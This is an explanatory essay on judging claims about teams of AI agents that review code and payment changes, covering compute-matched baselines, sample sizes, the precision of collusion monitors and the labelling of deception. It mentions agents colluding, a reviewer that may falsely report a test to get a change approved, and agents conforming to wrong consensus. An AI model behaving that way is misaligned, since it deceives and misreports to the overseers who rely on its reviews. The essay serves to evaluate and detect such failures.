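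In both studies, the wrongdoing or failing work was plain to any agent that looked, so neither shows how often a working reviewer that knows about misconduct will report it. The studies also didn't measure false reports. The whistleblowers were right about the cheating, but an agent that readily accuses others could be wrong so often that people stop reading its complaints. A developer would need to know how often agents make false accusations before giving them the power to punish one another.

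## How to assess a claim that such a system works

Suppose a supplier offers the online shop a team of five agents that hold a peer debate on each payment change and then vote. The supplier says the team judges 75% of changes correctly, compared with 70% for a single agent. The extra five points could come from better reasoning, but also from more computing or luck.

### A single agent with the same budget

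Five agents that each answer once and revise twice produce 15 answers, so comparing them with one answer from a single agent favors the team. A fairer test would let the single agent answer 15 times and keep its most common answer. Even the earlier vote of five agents that shared half their answers was right about 77% of the time, which would beat the supplier's team.

Counting answers still understates how much computation a debate uses, because the agents also read each other's reasoning. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's ten-agent debates, each agent read up to 140 tokens of reasoning from each of its nine peers, or up to 12,600 tokens per round across the team. A supplier should therefore state the budget in tokens or money.

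According to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents*, Stanford researchers compared a single agent with five team designs, including chains, debates and ensembles, all with the same computing budget. Across four models and two sets of multi-step reasoning questions, the single agent was almost always the best option or as good as the best. A single agent keeps everything in one line of reasoning, while a team can lose information at every handoff. This advantage depends on the agent handling long contexts well, so a team might still do better on a task such as searching months of payment logs.

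Earlier work was more favourable to teams. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) covered research up to February 2025 and found that teams often outperformed single agents but used more compute. It also noted a lack of direct comparisons in the field. These findings are consistent with the Stanford result, because a team can beat a single answer from an agent but lose to the same agent when it is given as much compute as the team.

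The single agent also needs a realistic way to choose among its answers. If an agent fixes a bug on 30% of attempts, at least one of five independent attempts will succeed 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Repeated sampling reaches that accuracy only if a test or a judge reliably picks out the successful attempt. A supplier who used the answer key to choose would overstate the accuracy of repeated sampling, and could overstate a debate's accuracy in the same way.

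### A consultant forced to defend falsehoods

Judged debate can also look better than it is when it is compared with a weak baseline, such as a consultant that has to defend an assigned answer even if that answer is wrong. To avoid this, Elasky and colleagues follow Roger (2024) in using open consultancy, where the consultant defends its own answer.

How often the consultant argues for the right answer can decide whether debate beats consultancy. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment, the consultant was right half the time. Consultancy would have matched debate if the consultant had been right about 70% of the time and judges had responded in the same way. Judges might have responded differently, though, because a consultant that believes a wrong answer could argue for it more convincingly than one assigned to defend it.

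Assigning a consultant false answers to defend is still a reasonable test if the worry is a dishonest consultant. But then debate should also be tested with dishonest critics as well as dishonest defenders of the answer. Experiments that assign one debater the correct answer guarantee the judge a truthful advocate, which a real overseer can't count on. That guarantee accounts for part of debate's lead over forced consultancy.

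### Telling a gain from luck

Even a fair comparison can mislead if it covers too few problems. Suppose the true accuracies really are 70% and 75%, and the supplier tests the agent and the team on separate sets of problems. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the supplier needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.70)² ≈ 1,250

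problems in each set. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With only 100 problems in each set, that chance drops to about 12%. The measured gain would also have to exceed 12 points to count as significant, so any significant gain would be more than twice the true one.

Giving both systems the same problems usually reduces the number of problems needed. Problems that both solve, or that neither solves, provide no information about which system is better. Suppose that out of every 100 problems, both systems solve 65, neither solves 20, only the team solves 10 and only the single agent solves 5. The supplier then needs about 470 problems, each given to both systems. The number is this low because the same problems tend to be hard for both. If success on one system were unrelated to success on the other, their results would differ on 40% of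 problems and the supplier would again need about 1,250.

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested Qwen on 1,017 mathematics problems, three times each, and the other models on samples of 100. They report a margin of error for accuracy of at most 3.0 points with 1,017 problems and 9.8 points with 100. For Qwen, private revision beat peer debate by 2.2 points, which is less than the 3.0-point margin, but a paired test can detect a gap of this size. Repeating the runs reduces noise from a model's changing answers, but the sample is still 1,017 problems, not 3,051.

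Elasky and colleagues use a paired bootstrap to measure how much the difference between debate and consultancy depends on which problems happened to be in the test set. They repeatedly draw problems at random from the set, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the difference each time.

Trying many protocols also raises the risk that one will appear to work by chance. If a supplier runs independent tests of 20 useless protocols at the 5% level, the chance of at least one statistically significant result is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Yao and colleagues tried 81 combinations of agent dispositions for one pair of models. If disposition had made no difference, tests at the 5% level would still have produced about four significant results on average, and about two of those would have looked like gains.

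The Holm correction, which Elasky and colleagues applied, adjusts for running several tests. With five tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/5, the next below 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. Their main results remained significant. However, the correction covers only the tests that a researcher counts, which leaves out prompts that a team dropped after a disappointing pilot. The shop could ask the supplier to rerun the winning protocol on new problems.

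### Alarms about rare failures

Accuracy on a balanced test is a poor guide to how a monitor will perform when failures are rare. Suppose collusion occurs in 1% of runs, and a monitor catches 90% of it while raising false alarms on 5% of honest runs. In 10,000 runs, it flags 90 of the 100 colluding runs and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15%, are correct. The table shows how this share changes with the rate of collusion for the same monitor.

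| Runs that involve collusion | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

A benchmark in which half the runs involve collusion would make the system look much better to a buyer than it is. AUROC doesn't reveal this problem, because it does not depend on how common collusion is.

Such a monitor can still help an overseer decide which runs to examine. Among the runs it does not flag, only about one in 1,000 involves collusion. The overseer could also put the 585 flagged runs through a second check. If that check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first monitor's, it would flag 81 colluding runs and about 25 honest ones, so about 77% of the remaining alarms would be correct. The second check would help much less if it tended to miss the same kinds of collusion and flag the same innocent messages as the first.

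When collusion is rare, a small rise in the false alarm rate greatly reduces the share of alarms that are right. Mohsin and Rahman's best probe caught 86% of attempts before the vote, with a 1% false alarm rate. If collusion occurred 1% of the time, about 46% of the probe's alarms would be right. In one transfer to a new task, the false alarm rate rose to 4%. If the probe still caught 86% of attempts, only 18% of its alarms would be right.

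### Labels for errors and deception

All these rates depend on someone knowing which runs failed. Researchers can ensure this by planting failures, but planted failures may be too easy to find. Kelly, in *Multi-Agent Orchestration*, describes an experiment by Hiroki Fukui in which groups of five agents reviewed code with three planted errors. Over 365 sessions, the detection rate was 100% in all six conditions, whether the group had a visible leader, a hidden one or none. Because every arrangement got a perfect score, the experiment can't show which is best, or how well any of them would detect a subtle bug such as the shop's.

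Natural failures are more realistic, but someone has to interpret them. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) sampled 100 failed peer debates and sorted them by hand. It attributed 65% to "collective delusion", in which agents reinforce one another's wrong assumptions, and 17% to the final selection missing a correct answer. The 65% is a share of failures, so it doesn't show how often debates fail. The cause is also uncertain, because a transcript alone can't show whether the agents would have made the same mistake separately.

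*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has a similar difficulty on a larger scale. It found premature consensus in 1,913 records of agents at work, and in 1,053 of those it identified agents that went along with the others without checking the answer. "Agents agree because others agree" is a causal claim, so testing it requires a control. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) used such controls and found that reconsidering the question and aligning with displayed answers explained most of the drop in disagreement during debate. Full debate added only a little more, though someone reading the transcripts could easily have credited the arguments with the whole drop.

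Deception is harder to label than error because the label depends on what the agent believed. Suppose the shop's reviewer reports that it tested a dropped connection, but the log contains no such test. The reviewer may have lied to get the change through, misread the log, or made up the test, as models sometimes make up facts. A researcher could show the same model the log in a separate conversation, where nothing depends on the answer, and ask whether the test took place. If the model answers correctly there, and falsely only when the truth would block the change, deception is more likely. Wording can also affect a model's answer, so the researcher would need to try several versions of the question. A private note planning to mislead would be better evidence, though the model might be playing a role that the scenario suggested.

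When researchers instruct an agent to deceive, the label records what they asked for. This may not match what the agent did, because some agents refuse. A detector can also score well just by recognising the instruction, as happened with the collusion probes.

Mistaken labels distort a detector's score most when deception is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs are deceptive, and labellers recognise all ten but also label 2% of the honest runs, about 20, as deceptive. A perfect detector would flag only the ten deceptive runs, so it would appear to miss two thirds of the 30 runs labelled deceptive. A detector that had learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes would score higher.

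### Consistency and predictability

A reported gain in average accuracy leaves out much of what the shop needs to know. Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures of reliability, most of which require repeated runs or altered conditions. For consistency of outcomes, they run each task several times, record the share p of runs that succeed, and average

(2p − 1)²

over the tasks. Suppose one agent always handles eight of ten kinds of payment change correctly and always gets the other two wrong. Another handles every kind correctly 80% of the time. Both have an accuracy of 80%, but their consistency scores are 1 and 0.36. The shop could send the two difficult kinds to a person if it used the first agent, while with the other agent it would have to check everything.

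Running each task too few times inflates this score. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but with five runs per task it would score 0.2 on average, and with a single run every agent scores 1. Other measures are based on how much an agent's actions and costs vary from run to run.

Robustness is the ratio of accuracy under changed conditions to normal accuracy, capped at 1. The changes include tool failures, reordered data and reworded instructions. If the accuracy of the supplier's team fell from 75% to 60% when someone rephrased the request, its robustness to wording would be 0.8.

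Rabanser and colleagues measure predictability as one minus the Brier score, so higher is better. A team that is right 75% of the time and always reports 75% confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.81, but its confidence doesn't help the shop choose which changes to check. If the team reported 90% confidence on the changes it got right and 30% on those it got wrong, it would score 0.97, and the shop could check only those with low confidence.

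The safety score measures how often an agent breaks a rule and how severe the consequences are. Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of their overall average, because an agent that did something catastrophic in 1% of runs would still score 0.99. They advise treating safety as a hard limit. A language model decides whether a violation occurred, so the score's accuracy depends on that model's judgments.

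Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose but reliability improved only a little, and the leading developers had similar scores. A claim that a newer model makes a review system more dependable therefore needs its own evidence.

Five agents can unanimously approve a change on one run and unanimously reject it on the next, so agreement within a team does not show that its decisions are consistent. Unanimity after a debate is also a poor substitute for a confidence score. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), the agents' errors became substantially more correlated during discussion, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent agents. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) stopped debates on engineering questions as soon as the agents agreed, which took 1.80 rounds on average. The agreed answers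 were right 82.6% of the time, and the agreement itself gave no way to identify the wrong ones.

### The claim about 75% of debates

People often repeat figures without the conditions attached to them. For example, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models as finding that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That figure comes from the smaller of the study's two leaderboards. On the larger one, the rate was 42%.

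VentureBeat's *AI teams agreed on the wrong answer in 75% of debates* (2026) reports a more striking figure. The article is labelled "Presented by Outshift", the Cisco division that develops new products. Outshift staged debates among teams of five agents, and 75% reportedly ended with every agent agreeing on the wrong outcome. Outshift's head, Vijoy Pandey, argues that companies need better ways to coordinate agents, and the article then presents four tools that Outshift has released to do this.

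The article does not name a paper as the source of the 75% figure. It links to a Berkeley study, but for a different claim, that misaligned goals account for about a third of agent failures. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) also gives the 75% figure, taking it from a piece by MIT Technology Review's custom content arm about Outshift's work. Both outlets are repeating one company's result, so the second report adds no evidence. Neither gives the number of debates, the models, the questions, or the answers agents gave before the discussion.

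Without a baseline, the result doesn't show whether debate helped or harmed. The debates may have helped if a single agent would have been wrong on 85% of the questions, but they did serious harm if it would have been wrong on only 20%. *Who Convinced Whom?* provides such a baseline for groups of three agents. It measures how often all three give the same wrong answer after a debate and after reflection without one, and separates cases by whether the initial majority was right. Debate consistently increased unanimous errors, which supports the direction of Outshift's claim but not its size.

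The word "unanimous" may also add less information than it seems to. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, every wrong decision was unanimous by the third round. If Outshift's teams behaved similarly, the 75% is essentially their error rate, and the main question is why they were wrong so often.

We can't judge how much the result owes to chance without knowing the number of debates. If 15 of 20 debates ended in a wrong consensus, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 89%. If 750 of 1,000 did, it runs from about 72% to 78%. Even a precise figure would apply only to the debates Outshift ran. The shop's own rate could be far lower, as the 17.4% for engineering questions suggests.

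The labels are the weakest part of the wider claim. SuperDataScience's *Connection Is Not Cognition* (2026), a podcast page, says that Outshift found a "cognitive failure" in every session it examined from its own deployments and public records. Newsroom America instead attributes the finding to an experiment with ChatDev, a team of agents that write software. It adds that sessions with one failure were 98% accurate, those with two were 81% accurate, and those with three were 16% accurate. Most buyers would not use the word "failure" for something that leaves sessions 98% accurate.

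*MASIF* (2026) found something similar in 1,828 records of agent teams. Faults such as unnecessary actions and misunderstandings appeared in 54.3% of successful runs and 75.2% of failed ones. About 86% of all runs failed, compared with about 89% of runs with at least one fault, so finding a fault barely raised the likelihood that a run had failed. A tool that finds a fault in every session can't separate good sessions from bad unless it also counts or grades the faults. Outshift's accuracy figures suggest that counting might work, but long or difficult tasks give agents more opportunities for mistakes, so the count may partly measure difficulty.

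Pandey also treats low token use as a warning sign, because agents that give in early use fewer tokens. But agents also agree quickly when a question is easy. To distinguish giving in from easy agreement, Outshift would have to report accuracy separately for short and long debates on questions of similar difficulty. It would also have to repeat the debates, because a team that always makes the same mistake needs a different remedy from one whose answers vary between runs.

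The remedy also depends on how the agents came to agree. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes between false consensus caused by shared errors and by conformity. VentureBeat describes agents backing off their positions, which suggests conformity. If so, counting the agents' first answers might have prevented many of the errors without extra computation. If the agents were wrong from the start, neither counting first answers nor improving coordination would help much.

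### A developer's figure for its own reviewer

OpenAI reports that authors respond to 52.7% of its code reviewer's comments with a code change. The origin of this figure is much clearer, since the company's own researchers published it and it comes from real work. The denominator is also clearly defined as the number of comments.

On its own, though, this figure doesn't show how much the reviewer improves the code. A change after a comment doesn't prove that the comment was right. Some authors will make a harmless edit to satisfy the reviewer, and a coding agent that defers to criticism would raise the figure without improving the code. The figure also leaves out bugs that the reviewer missed, so a reviewer could raise it by commenting only on the most obvious faults.

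The shop could measure the benefit directly by sending a random half of its low-risk changes through the reviewer and comparing how many from each half later cause a fault. Nobody has to judge the reviewer's comments, but the test takes a long time because faults are rare. If 2% of changes cause a fault without the reviewer and 1% do with it, the shop would need about 2,300 changes in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
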